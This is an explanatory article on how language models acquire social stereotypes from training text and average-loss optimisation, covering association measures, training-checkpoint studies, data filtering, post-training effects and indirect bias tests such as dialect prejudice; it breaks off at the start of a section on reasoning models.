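# Learned Stereotypes and Average-Performance Optimisation as Sources of Bias in Machine Learning

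## What bias, stereotype and average performance mean

Bias in machine learning is a systematic difference in how a model treats groups of people. A group is a set of people, or of data points about them, that share an attribute such as sex, dialect or skin tone. Speech recognition software may make more errors with one dialect than another, and a chatbot may write "he" for every surgeon, even though nobody intended either. Unintended bias has at least three sources. Models learn stereotypes from their training data. Training optimises average performance, and a small group has little effect on an average. Once people use a model, its outputs change the data that it or a later model learns from, which can widen a small gap between groups or create a new one.

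### How training works

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. To train a model, engineers run it on examples with known right answers and score each of its answers with a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answer is. A program then changes every parameter slightly to reduce the mean loss, and repeats this many times.

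For a language model, the right answer is the word that comes next in the text. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. Jurafsky and Martin define the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. If that word was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it was "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. A model that gave the right word all its probability would have a loss of zero.

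Average-loss minimisation, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), means choosing the model with the lowest mean loss over all training examples. The same method is used to train systems that match faces and systems that read X-rays; only the examples and the correct answers differ. The method does not depend on whom the examples are about. An engineer can calculate a group loss, which is the mean loss on one group's examples, but ordinary training does not use it.

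A language model goes through several rounds of training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous collection of text, mostly web pages. The model can then continue almost any text plausibly, but that does not yet make it useful. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which someone asked a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

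Post-training, the later stages of training, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then use preference training, which takes pairs of answers to the same request and makes the one that human raters (or another model standing in for them) preferred more probable and the one they rejected less so. Common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Many recent models get a further round of training on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers.

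*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes training in this order. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one version of the model was trained on 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, then on about 2.3 million worked examples and about 200,000 preference pairs. Even if each worked example were ten thousand tokens long, together they would amount to less than half a per cent of the pretraining text. Most of a model's opportunities to link groups with traits therefore come during pretraining. Developers mostly try to remove harmful output later, in post-training, so an assistant's polished answers may not reveal every association the model learned in pretraining.

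### Stereotypes, warmth and competence

A stereotype is a generalised belief about a group that people apply to its individual members. Some scholars define the term more broadly than others. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Rethinking Research on Stereotypes*, call stereotypes overgeneralisations, which ascribe one trait to everybody in a group and ignore the differences between its members. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, include any characteristic associated with a social category, whether true or false. This section uses the broader definition for models because it leaves open whether they have beliefs. A stereotype in a model is therefore an association between a group and a trait that shapes the model's output.

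A stereotype can be positive. If a group has a reputation for being good at mathematics, people react with surprise, or worse, to a member who is bad at it, and Shejole and Bhattacharyya count this reaction as harm too.

Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues give the best-known account of what stereotypes contain in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002). They argue that people who meet strangers want to know what the strangers intend and whether they are able to carry it out. The first is a judgement of warmth and the second a judgement of competence. The two vary separately, which gives four combinations of high and low, each with its own emotion. The examples are American ones of the time.

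| Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Emotion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Admiration | One's own group, the middle class |
| High | Low | Pity | Elderly people, housewives |
| Low | High | Envy | Rich people, Asians |
| Low | Low | Contempt | Welfare recipients |

Fiske and colleagues had nine varied samples of people rate a range of groups, and many of the stereotypes were mixed, high on either warmth or competence and low on the other. The ratings followed from a group's social position. Raters saw high-status groups as competent, and groups that competed with others as cold. When testing a model, praise in its output is therefore weak evidence that it is free of stereotypes, because a text can describe every old woman as kind and none as capable without using an unkind word.

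Shejole and Bhattacharyya discuss the warmth-and-competence model alongside an alternative, the ABC model. In the research behind the ABC model, people sorted groups however they liked. They did so mainly by socioeconomic power and ideological outlook, with warmth a by-product of the two. Nicolas and Caliskan asked three language models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories. Warmth and competence covered about 54 per cent of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63 per cent of those from Llama 3. Fourteen dimensions, including health, appearance and emotion, covered roughly 90 per cent. These dimensions held up in *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* when Nicolas and Caliskan (2025) added the newer ChatGPT 4.5. Warmth and competence are therefore the largest part of the stereotype content, but a test confined to them would miss more than a third of it.

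Stereotypes can differ in which traits people emphasise, even when the ratings are similar. Nicolas and Caliskan note from earlier survey work that Americans rate nurses and doctors about equally on both warmth and competence, but when people describe them in their own words, they talk mostly about the warmth of nurses and the competence of doctors.

### Four things that go by the name of bias

Psychologists reserve "bias" for an inclination to favour or disfavour someone. People writing about machine learning use the word much more loosely, and *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, a study of image-tagging systems, argues that it often conflates different concerns. At least four of these concerns need separate treatment, because each requires a different check.

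- An association that matches real frequencies. The model links surgeons with men about as strongly as the profession does. The check is a count of actual surgeons. A count of pronouns in the training text will not do, since the text may itself be off.
- A stereotype applied to an individual. The model treats one particular surgeon as a man because of that link alone. Here a tester looks at single cases, and at whether evidence about the person changes the output.
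- A higher error rate for one group. Speech transcription, for instance, works less well for older speakers and for speakers of African American English, as Jurafsky and Martin report. The tester needs the right answers, sorted by group. No stereotype has to be involved; too few recordings of older people could be enough.
- An unequal decision. Members of one group get fewer interviews, smaller loans or more police attention than comparable members of another. The tester compares outcomes, and has to say what "comparable" means, which is often where the quarrel lies.

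### The surgeon who is probably a man

Take a model that writes "he" for a surgeon, in a world where most surgeons are men. To have numbers, suppose that 70 in every 100 surgeons are men and that the training text keeps to the same proportions, so that "The surgeon said that" continues 70 times with "he" and 30 times with "she". (The textbook by Jurafsky and Martin has a near twin of this sentence, about a professor, to show how a model might come to link a profession only with male pronouns.)

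If the model gives "he" the probability p and "she" the rest, its mean loss is −(0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)). The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9, and its minimum is at exactly p = 0.7. A model that reaches this minimum has learned something true about the profession, which a probability of 0.5 would describe less well. If someone asks what share of surgeons are women, the correct answer is 30 per cent, and a model with the association removed could not give it. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, defend some unflattering associations on the same ground. Depicting less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy fairly and help in designing policy, and a lender whose system lacked the association might approve loans without the support that borrowers need.

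Suppose a model has to choose a pronoun for one surgeon, and 70 surgeons in 100 are men. If it always picks the more likely pronoun, it is wrong for 30 surgeons in 100, including every woman and none of the men. Such a model also exaggerates the imbalance in its data, an effect known as bias amplification. Its average error is still lower than if it drew the pronoun at random according to its probabilities, which would make it wrong for 30 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women, or 42 per cent of surgeons overall.

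Someone who must guess an unknown surgeon's sex with no other information should guess that the surgeon is a man, but a writer rarely has to guess. The writer can use "they" or the surgeon's name, or ask the user. There is usually other evidence too. Suppose the text gives a first name that is 99 times as common among women as among men. The odds that the surgeon is a man then fall from 7:3 to 7:297, or about 2 per cent, so the statistics no longer justify a model's use of "he".

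A hospital that used the same figure in hiring would make a different mistake. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for surgical posts, and half of each group, 35 men and 15 women, are good enough. Men make up 70 per cent of the good candidates, but every applicant, man or woman, has the same one-in-two chance of being good. The hospital therefore cannot use the share of men among surgeons to predict how well a given woman would operate. A system that marks women down because few surgeons are women is unjust, and it also miscalculates their chance of being good.

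Cases are harder when the group figure does bear on the quality in question, as with education and repayment in Chien and Danks's example. A lender who uses it may make fewer mistakes on average but will misjudge some reliable borrowers with little schooling. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the lender owes each applicant and how much it would cost to find out more about them, which accuracy figures do not measure.

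### Harm through portrayal and harm through allocation

Bias can hurt people through what they receive or how they are portrayed. A group suffers allocative harm when it gets less of something material, such as jobs, loans or medical care, or more of something unwelcome, such as suspicion. It suffers representational harm when a system demeans its members, leaves them out or fixes them in a role. Chien and Danks separate the two with the example of a loan applicant whom a system labels a credit risk but still approves. The applicant gets the money, so there is no allocative harm, but there is representational harm if the label is wrong and the applicant thinks less of themselves because of it. Conversely, a hiring tool can cause allocative harm without representational harm by pushing women down a list that no applicant ever sees.

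A higher error rate doesn't fit neatly under either allocation or portrayal. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, a review of 172 studies, classes it separately as quality-of-service harm, alongside allocation, portrayal and two broader kinds. A garbled text message is only a nuisance, but a false face match that leads the police to the wrong door is also an allocation harm, because it places suspicion on the wrong person.

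Portrayal is much harder to measure than allocation, and researchers disagree about what to look for. Most definitions go by visible behaviour, such as demeaning language or incitement to hatred. Chien and Danks object that these definitions leave out how seeing a biased output changes anyone's behaviour. They would define the harm as the changes in people's minds: narrower ambitions, more stress, a lower opinion of one's own group. Their definition includes damage that never shows in conduct, but it is hard to apply because users tire of questionnaires and answer them unreliably. Chien and Danks concede that testers will often have to use behaviour as an indirect sign. They also say that an effect too small to matter for one person's decision to apply for a job can add up across a group. If stories about male surgeons put even a few per cent of girls off surgery, fewer women will apply for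 a hospital's surgical jobs, whatever hiring system it uses to rank the applicants.

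## How language models learn stereotypes from text

A language model is trained to predict the next word, so it learns which words tend to occur together. "Coffee" makes "cup" more likely, and "nurse" makes "she" more likely if the training text mostly describes nurses as women. The model learns both associations in the same way, because each lowers the training loss.

### Counting words that occur together

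Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For two words u and v,

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ],

where P(u) is the share of passages that contain u, and P(u, v) is the share that contain both words. A PMI of zero means that the words meet exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means that they meet less often.

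In a hypothetical collection of 1,000,000 passages, "nurse" occurs in 1,000 and "she" in 50,000. One passage in twenty contains "she", so if the two words occurred independently, about 50 of the 1,000 "nurse" passages would contain it. If 150 do, that is three times the number expected by chance, and the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

Suppose "nurse" occurs with "he" in another 50 passages, and a model has to fill in the pronoun in all 200, given only that the passage is about a nurse. As with the surgeon's pronoun, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the text, 75 per cent for "she" and 25 per cent for "he".

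PMI also accounts for how common each word is overall. If "he" occurs in 100,000 passages, it would be expected to appear with "nurse" in 100 of them by chance. It actually does so in 50, so its PMI with "nurse" is −1. The PMI of "she" with "nurse" is higher by 2.58, or log₂ 6, because "she" is three times as common as "he" near "nurse" but only half as common in the whole collection. Researchers can use this difference to measure how strongly a text links nurses with women, because a word's overall frequency does not inflate it.

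A real model predicts from much more than one word of context, and it uses the same parameters for every text. An association it learned about nurses from hospital memoirs therefore carries over to a nurse in a new story. The model could not write new sentences without this ability, but it also applies the association to individuals about whom the text gives no evidence.

### Word embeddings and the association test

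Researchers first measured these associations in word embeddings, which are much simpler than today's language models. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers (often about 300) that gives the word's position in space. Words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

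Directions in this space also represent meaning. The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so a program can search for other pairs that differ in the same way. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, generated such pairs and asked crowd workers to judge them. Ten raters called the pair "midwife" and "doctor" biased, and nine called "nurse" and "surgeon" biased. The researchers then removed the gender direction from words that should be gender-neutral. This got rid of the worst pairs, although eight raters still called "hostess" and "bartender" biased.

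Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned the idea into a statistical test, and the journal *Science* published the work in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. The embedding version starts with two sets of attribute words, such as career words A ("salary", "office") and family words B ("home", "wedding"). Each target word w gets a score:

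s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B.

The effect size then compares two sets of target words, such as male names X and female names Y:

d = [mean score of X − mean score of Y] / standard deviation of the scores in X and Y together.

Suppose the male names average a score of 0.10 and the female names −0.08, and the standard deviation over all the names is 0.10. Then d is 0.18 / 0.10, or 1.8. In an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, Caliskan and colleagues measured a d of 1.81. They also found that female words were closer to the arts than to mathematics (d = 1.06), and that European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. The same was true of flower names compared with insect names.

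People who took the career and family test had an effect size of 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues warn that this is not comparable with the embedding's 1.81, because the subjects of their test are words, not people. The embedding's effect size also cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 whenever all the words within each set score alike, however small the gap between the sets. An effect size of 1.81 therefore means that the scores of male and female names hardly overlap, but it does not show how far apart they are. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also recommends caution, because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias.

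Caliskan and colleagues also compared how strongly the embedding associated 50 occupations with female words against the share of women in those jobs in the United States, and found a correlation of 0.90. The embedding contained accurate information about jobs as well as a bias in favour of white people's names, and both came from the same statistics about which words appear near each other.

### When bias appears during training

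A finished embedding can't show when in training a stereotype arises. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) examined this in language models by testing over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers save during training. It focused on Olmo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about one billion parameters. It also tested the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Olmo 2 and an older open family called Pythia.

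Yahia and colleagues used two benchmarks made up of sentences that differ in a word or two. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs. In one, the first sentence states that old people can't learn new tricks, and the second states the same of young people. StereoSet has 2,106 similar items. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length, and 50 per cent counts as neutral. Yahia and colleagues relied on such pairs because early checkpoints cannot yet answer questions. On a multiple-choice test, the smaller models tended to repeat one answer letter whatever the question was.

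Most of the bias in Olmo 2 1B appeared very early, as its scores on CrowS-Pairs show.

| Point in training | Share of pretraining completed | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| Step 40,000 | 2.1% | 58.4% |
| Step 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 100% | 59.7% |
| After training on worked examples | 100% | 59.1% |
| Finished assistant | 100% | 59.7% |

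Yahia and colleagues found that the bias score rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, or about 7 per cent of pretraining, by which point nearly nine-tenths of the total rise had happened. The model's general language ability improved over the same period. Across the pretraining checkpoints, the bias score correlated at 0.90 with success at predicting the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because any two things a model learns early and then keeps will produce a similar correlation.

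The comparison with pointwise mutual information (PMI) is better evidence. One sentence pair calls Italy a country of lazy people in one version and of diligent people in the other. For each pair, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the group word occurred within 40 words of each trait word in a sample of the model's own pretraining text. They calculated a PMI for each trait word, subtracted one from the other, and checked whether the model favoured the stereotype most in the pairs with the largest gaps, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. Untrained models showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the positive correlation was consistently significant in both Olmo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both benchmarks, and in Olmo 2 it stayed roughly level through post-training. It also held for most types of bias when each was tested separately.

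This comparison is between sentence pairs at a single checkpoint, so training time can't explain the result. The result is still a correlation, since nobody altered the text. PMI is also a crude measure, because a passage denying that Italians are lazy strengthens the link between "Italy" and "lazy" as much as one asserting it.

The benchmarks measure which of two ready-made sentences a model assigns a higher probability, not what it would write or decide. They also count a narrow preference the same as a strong one, so a model that slightly favoured the stereotype in every pair would score 100 per cent. Olmo 2 1B favoured the stereotyped sentence in only 21 per cent of the religion pairs before any training, so the wording of the pairs must have moved the score away from 50 per cent. The direction of the preference can also depend on the benchmark, as ten small Pythia models averaged 38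 per cent on religion in CrowS-Pairs and 64 per cent in StereoSet. Changes in a score during training are therefore more informative than its level.

### Random seeds and data recipes

The ten small Pythia models differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's initial parameters and the order in which it reads its data. Their overall scores ranged from 48.8 to 52.8 per cent on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6 to 59.5 per cent on StereoSet. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged much more widely, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the range reflects a difference of 14 pairs. The most neutral seed on one benchmark was not the most neutral on the other, and a developer could not remove bias by choosing a particular seed.

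Models trained on identical text with different seeds can differ by three or four points, so a difference of that size between other models may be due to the seed alone. Yahia and colleagues next compared 25 models that had the same design and amount of training but were trained on different text. For some of these models, the developers had removed one or two sources from Dolma 1.7, a large open collection of text.

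| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7, complete | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| Without computer code | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| Without code and mathematics | 56.5% | 61.6% |
| Without the discussion site Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Without Flan, a set of worked instructions | 55.3% | 61.4% |

Removing a source never changed either overall score by a full point, a smaller change than a different random seed can produce. The results give little support for blaming Reddit for the prejudices of language models. Removing it brought the gender score closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but it raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other. Most of these associations seem to occur throughout the collection, so a model can learn them just as well from the remaining sources.

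### What post-training leaves in place

The overall score of Olmo 2 1B hardly changed during post-training, but the model's internal workings could still have changed. Yahia and colleagues checked for this with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run to another. They used small versions of Olmo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

The method has three runs. In the first, the model reads both sentences of a pair normally, and the researchers record its internal state at every word and layer. On the gender pairs, Olmo 2 before post-training favours the stereotyped sentence by 0.241, measured as a difference in average log-probability. In the second run, the researchers add random noise to the word for the group, and the preference falls to 0.145. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the original state at one word and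 one layer. Restoring the state at the group word in the first layer reverses 70 per cent of the drop, bringing the preference back to about 0.21. Repeating this across words and layers shows where in the network the preference depends on the group.

Yahia and colleagues then swapped states between each pretrained model and its post-trained version. If post-training had rebuilt the model's representation of a group, a state from the pretrained model should have worked badly in the post-trained one. But swapping states at the group word in the first layer changed the share recovered by at most 0.024, compared with giving each model its own state. The preferences did change somewhat in strength, with stereotypes about professions growing by 14 per cent in Olmo 2 and 10 per cent in Qwen 2.5, and falling by 9 per cent in Llama 3.2. The researchers conclude that post-training largely preserves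 what the models learned in pretraining.

That seems right for these small models, but the swap is weaker evidence than it looks. Post-training had barely changed the parameters. The median cosine similarity between the old and new weights was between 0.987 and 0.9999, so swapping states between the two networks would probably work on any subject. The noise also removed only about 40 per cent of the gender preference in Olmo 2. Some of the remainder may have nothing to do with the group, because one trait word can be more common than the other.

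Other measures do show that post-training changes what a model writes. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of Olmo 3 7B write 9,600 short narratives about workers whose sex the prompt did not specify. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after training on worked examples, 2.8 times after preference training and 3.1 times after the last stage. Multiplying the odds by 3.1 would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 76 per cent. Post-training made women more common overall, but it did not remove the stereotypes about who does which job. Across all versions, the odds of a woman were 8 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

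Fine-tuning can also increase bias. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) gave models openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and" and checked how the continuations portrayed the person. In most of the models, training on worked examples followed by DPO increased bias against transgender and nonbinary people, whereas DPO alone usually reduced it. An unchanged score on sentence pairs therefore doesn't show how an assistant will describe people, so finished assistants need to be tested with different methods.

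### Experiments that change the text

Showing that training text causes a bias requires changing the text and nothing else. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) did this for "us versus them" thinking, the tendency to favour one's own group and dislike others, in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They first had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", then classified the results as positive, neutral or negative with a separate program. Across the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher after "They are". Human sentences from four web collections showed the same pattern more weakly, at 68 and 69 per cent.

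Hu and colleagues gave existing models further training on Twitter posts by American Republicans and Democrats, because training large models from scratch on altered text would have cost too much. Before this further training, the models' "we" sentences were 86 per cent more likely to be positive than their "they" sentences, and afterwards they were 361 per cent more likely. The "they" sentences went from being 82 per cent more likely to be negative to 550 per cent more likely.

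They then trained seven versions of the smallest GPT-2 model, one on all the posts and six on the posts with some sentences removed. For those six, they removed either half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing half made little difference. Removing all the sentences of one kind reduced both biases further, and removing all of both kinds brought the biases down to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it.

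The versions differed only in their training text, so the text caused the difference. It is less clear how far the result extends to pretraining. The models were trained on the Twitter posts last, and a few million words at the end of training may affect a model more than the same words mixed into a web collection. The researchers also removed exactly the kind of sentence they were going to measure, which a developer can do only for a bias that somebody has already identified.

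### The mirror argument

If models copy associations from text, and text records how people live and think, then a biased model might only reflect society, and the fault would lie with society. The 0.90 correlation between the embedding and American jobs is the best evidence for this view. As further evidence, Hu and colleagues found that in 44 of their 56 models, favouritism towards "us" did not differ statistically from the average in human web text.

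However, a correlation shows only that the jobs are in roughly the right order. An embedding that made every occupation seem 20 percentage points more male than it is would have the same correlation. Gadhia and colleagues compared the actual percentages and found that the pretrained Olmo 3 overestimated the share of women, relative to US labour statistics, in nearly all of 84 occupations.

Text is a poor record of the world because people write about what is unusual. In a hypothetical town of 9,000 locals and 1,000 newcomers, 1 per cent of each group commits a crime in a year. The local newspaper covers all 100 crimes. It mentions that the offender is a newcomer in the 10 cases where this is true, but never mentions that an offender is a local. It also prints 10 stories that use the word "newcomer" but are about other subjects, such as a new restaurant, so half of the stories that mention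 newcomers are about crime. A model that fitted the newspaper perfectly would associate newcomers with crime 50 per cent of the time, although only 1 per cent of them offend. It would learn no such association for locals, who offend at the same rate. Neither a better model nor more text from the same newspaper would correct this error.

Text also over-represents some writers. Suppose members of a group write 10 per cent of the sentences about it, and 20 per cent of their sentences are unflattering, compared with 60 per cent of those by outsiders. A perfect model of this text would produce an unflattering sentence 56 per cent of the time, which is much closer to the outsiders' rate than to the members'. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that language reveals which group is culturally dominant, and they propose testing this by comparing newspapers from towns with different populations.

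Models do not reproduce their training text exactly, and some exaggerate its imbalances. In the worked examples used to train Olmo 3, most of the occupations that Gadhia and colleagues studied appeared mainly with men, yet the model wrote about women more often after training on them. Female words were 7.7 per cent more common than male words across all the examples, but that difference is too small to explain the change.

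As the mirror argument holds, a model can learn a bias that nobody intended, but developers still influence the result. They choose which text to collect, how much of each kind to use and when to stop training. Caliskan and colleagues point out that a company may switch off learning once a product is in use, so a model can keep repeating an old association after people's views have changed.

### What data filtering can and cannot do

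Princeton CITP's blog post on the embedding study, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, argues that AI trained on language will inevitably absorb the biases in it. That claim is too strong for any single association, since Hu and colleagues nearly removed one by deleting sentences. It is much more plausible for associations in general, because text with no associations would teach a model very little.

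Filtering works best when a bias sits in recognisable sentences, such as insults. A filter for hateful language would not remove the link between nurses and women, because the passages that create it need not be offensive. In the example with 150 "she" passages and 50 "he" passages, a developer who wanted an even split would have to delete 100 of the "she" passages, which is half of all the passages that contain "nurse" and a pronoun. The remaining text would also misrepresent how many nurses are women. Deleting one obvious cue may not be enough either. Caliskan and colleagues warn that withholding people's names from a system is too simple a remedy, because bias also enters through other information associated with their group.

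Broader filters have had mixed effects, so developers cannot assume that filtering text for quality will reduce bias. Among the 25 models that Yahia and colleagues compared, one trained on a web collection called DCLM-Baseline scored 59.2 per cent on CrowS-Pairs. Two others were trained on the pages from that collection that a program rated highest for educational value. The model trained on the top 10 per cent scored 55.4, and the one trained on the top 3 per cent scored 52.0. This 7-point drop is larger than the spread between seeds, though the StereoSet score fell by only 2 points. Another quality filter, which kept the best tenth of a collection, lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 1.9 points for DCLM-Baseline but raised it by 3.7 for a different collection.

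Yahia and colleagues recommend acting during pretraining because later stages change so little. Their results suggest this would be difficult too, but the later remedies also have problems. One is to retrain a finished model on text with the groups swapped, so that "she" becomes "he" and the reverse. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, tried this on a medium-sized GPT-2, and its gender score on StereoSet fell only from 65.6 to 63.3 per cent. They then trained small additional networks to edit the model's parameters directly, which brought the score to 49.4 per cent. The edit also lowered the model's language score by 8.8 percentage points from 93.4 per cent. This score is the share of cases in which the model rates a sensible word as more likely than a meaningless one, such as "fish" in a sentence comparing girls with boys. In the larger Llama 3 8B, the same method took the gender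 score from 72.3 to 49.2 per cent and lowered the language score by 13.4 points.

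## Stereotypes that show only in indirect tests

Developers train assistants to avoid demeaning answers about groups, so a direct question no longer reveals much about a model's stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 BBQ, a standard benchmark that tests whether a model guesses from a stereotype when the text does not contain the answer. GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked the information 98 per cent of the time. In another task, they asked GPT-4 to write "black" or "white" beside each of 16 words. In one reply, it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words, such as "glorious", and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

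### Explicit and implicit bias

Explicit bias is bias in a model's answers to direct questions about a group, while implicit bias is bias in the choices it makes when it isn't asked for its view of the group. To test for implicit bias, a tester may only hint at the group, through a name or a dialect, or may name the group but set a task about something else, such as writing a story.

"Implicit" describes how the tester measures the bias. It does not mean that the model has an unconscious mind or a hidden opinion. Bai and colleagues state that an indirect measurement reveals nothing about conscious or unconscious states, in models or in people.

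Psychologists disagree about what indirect tests measure even in people. Many researchers have taken differences in sorting speed on the Implicit Association Test as a sign of automatic associations. *New study challenges the core assumption...* (Dolan, 2026) reports on an analysis of 109,000 test sessions across 39 topics, which suggests that the scores depend more on a conscious effort to avoid mistakes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes another view, in which people learn associations from things that repeatedly appear together in their surroundings. Language models learn from text in a similar way, and neither people nor models need a hidden prejudice to form such associations.

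### Dialect as a hint of race

The best-known indirect test of a language model uses dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise method, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy" with "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities a model gave to the adjectives that could follow. No prompt mentioned race. Unpaired tweets, which differed in topic as well as dialect, gave similar results to the paired ones.

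Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest being GPT-4. When they asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-4's top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The researchers compared the models' associations with four surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes, from 1933 to 2012. The stereotypes the models associated with the dialect most closely matched those in the 1933 survey, and were more negative than those in any of the four.

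Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general penalty for dialects nor one for departures from standard English could explain the models' results. The associations grew stronger in texts with more features of African American English, and single features, such as "be" for a habitual action, were enough to produce them.

Dialect also affected the models' choices. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In a hypothetical trial where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over a life sentence in 27.7 per cent of cases for African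 American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. In the paired tweets, however, both defendants said the same thing, and dialect has no bearing on guilt.

### Pairing words and assigning tasks

Many commercial models do not let researchers see the probabilities behind their answers. Bai and colleagues therefore designed a test that needs only the written output. The prompt gives two labels for groups, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of words, and asks the model to write one label beside each word. The score is

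(share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1.

The score is 0 for an even split, 1 for a fully stereotyped split and −1 for a fully reversed one. In one reply about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics. That reply scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. The reply that divided pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black" scores 1.

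Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models and 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They found bias on 19 of them. The strongest bias was on race, and larger models tended to show more bias. Some results went against the usual direction. On sexual orientation, for example, the models favoured gay people.

The scores for "black" and "white" probably overstate racial bias, because both words also name colours, and English uses "black" for bad moods and bad days. When the test used African family names instead, the bias was smaller. The prompt also forces the model to make a choice that has no right answer, so it can do little except fall back on conventional associations.

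The researchers also tested the models' decisions. In one prompt, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. GPT-4 tended to choose Julia for the wedding workshop. It was also more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and those with Caucasian names for supervisory posts. The models again showed a bias on 19 of the 21 topics, although it was weaker than in the word lists. They refused to answer about a fifth of the decision prompts and none of the word lists.

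GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time. It usually agreed that a particular female student should study science, but it showed more bias when it had to assign science to one student and the humanities to another. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference training might be partly responsible, since it also relies on comparisons between two options, but they did not test this. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased advice than one who asks about each applicant separately.

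### What happens when models reason

Newer models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lai (2026) argues in *When AI Hesitates* that the final answer alone cannot show how a model reached it, and that the amount of reasoning can reveal more, much as response times do in people. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) measured the amount of reasoning by counting tokens.

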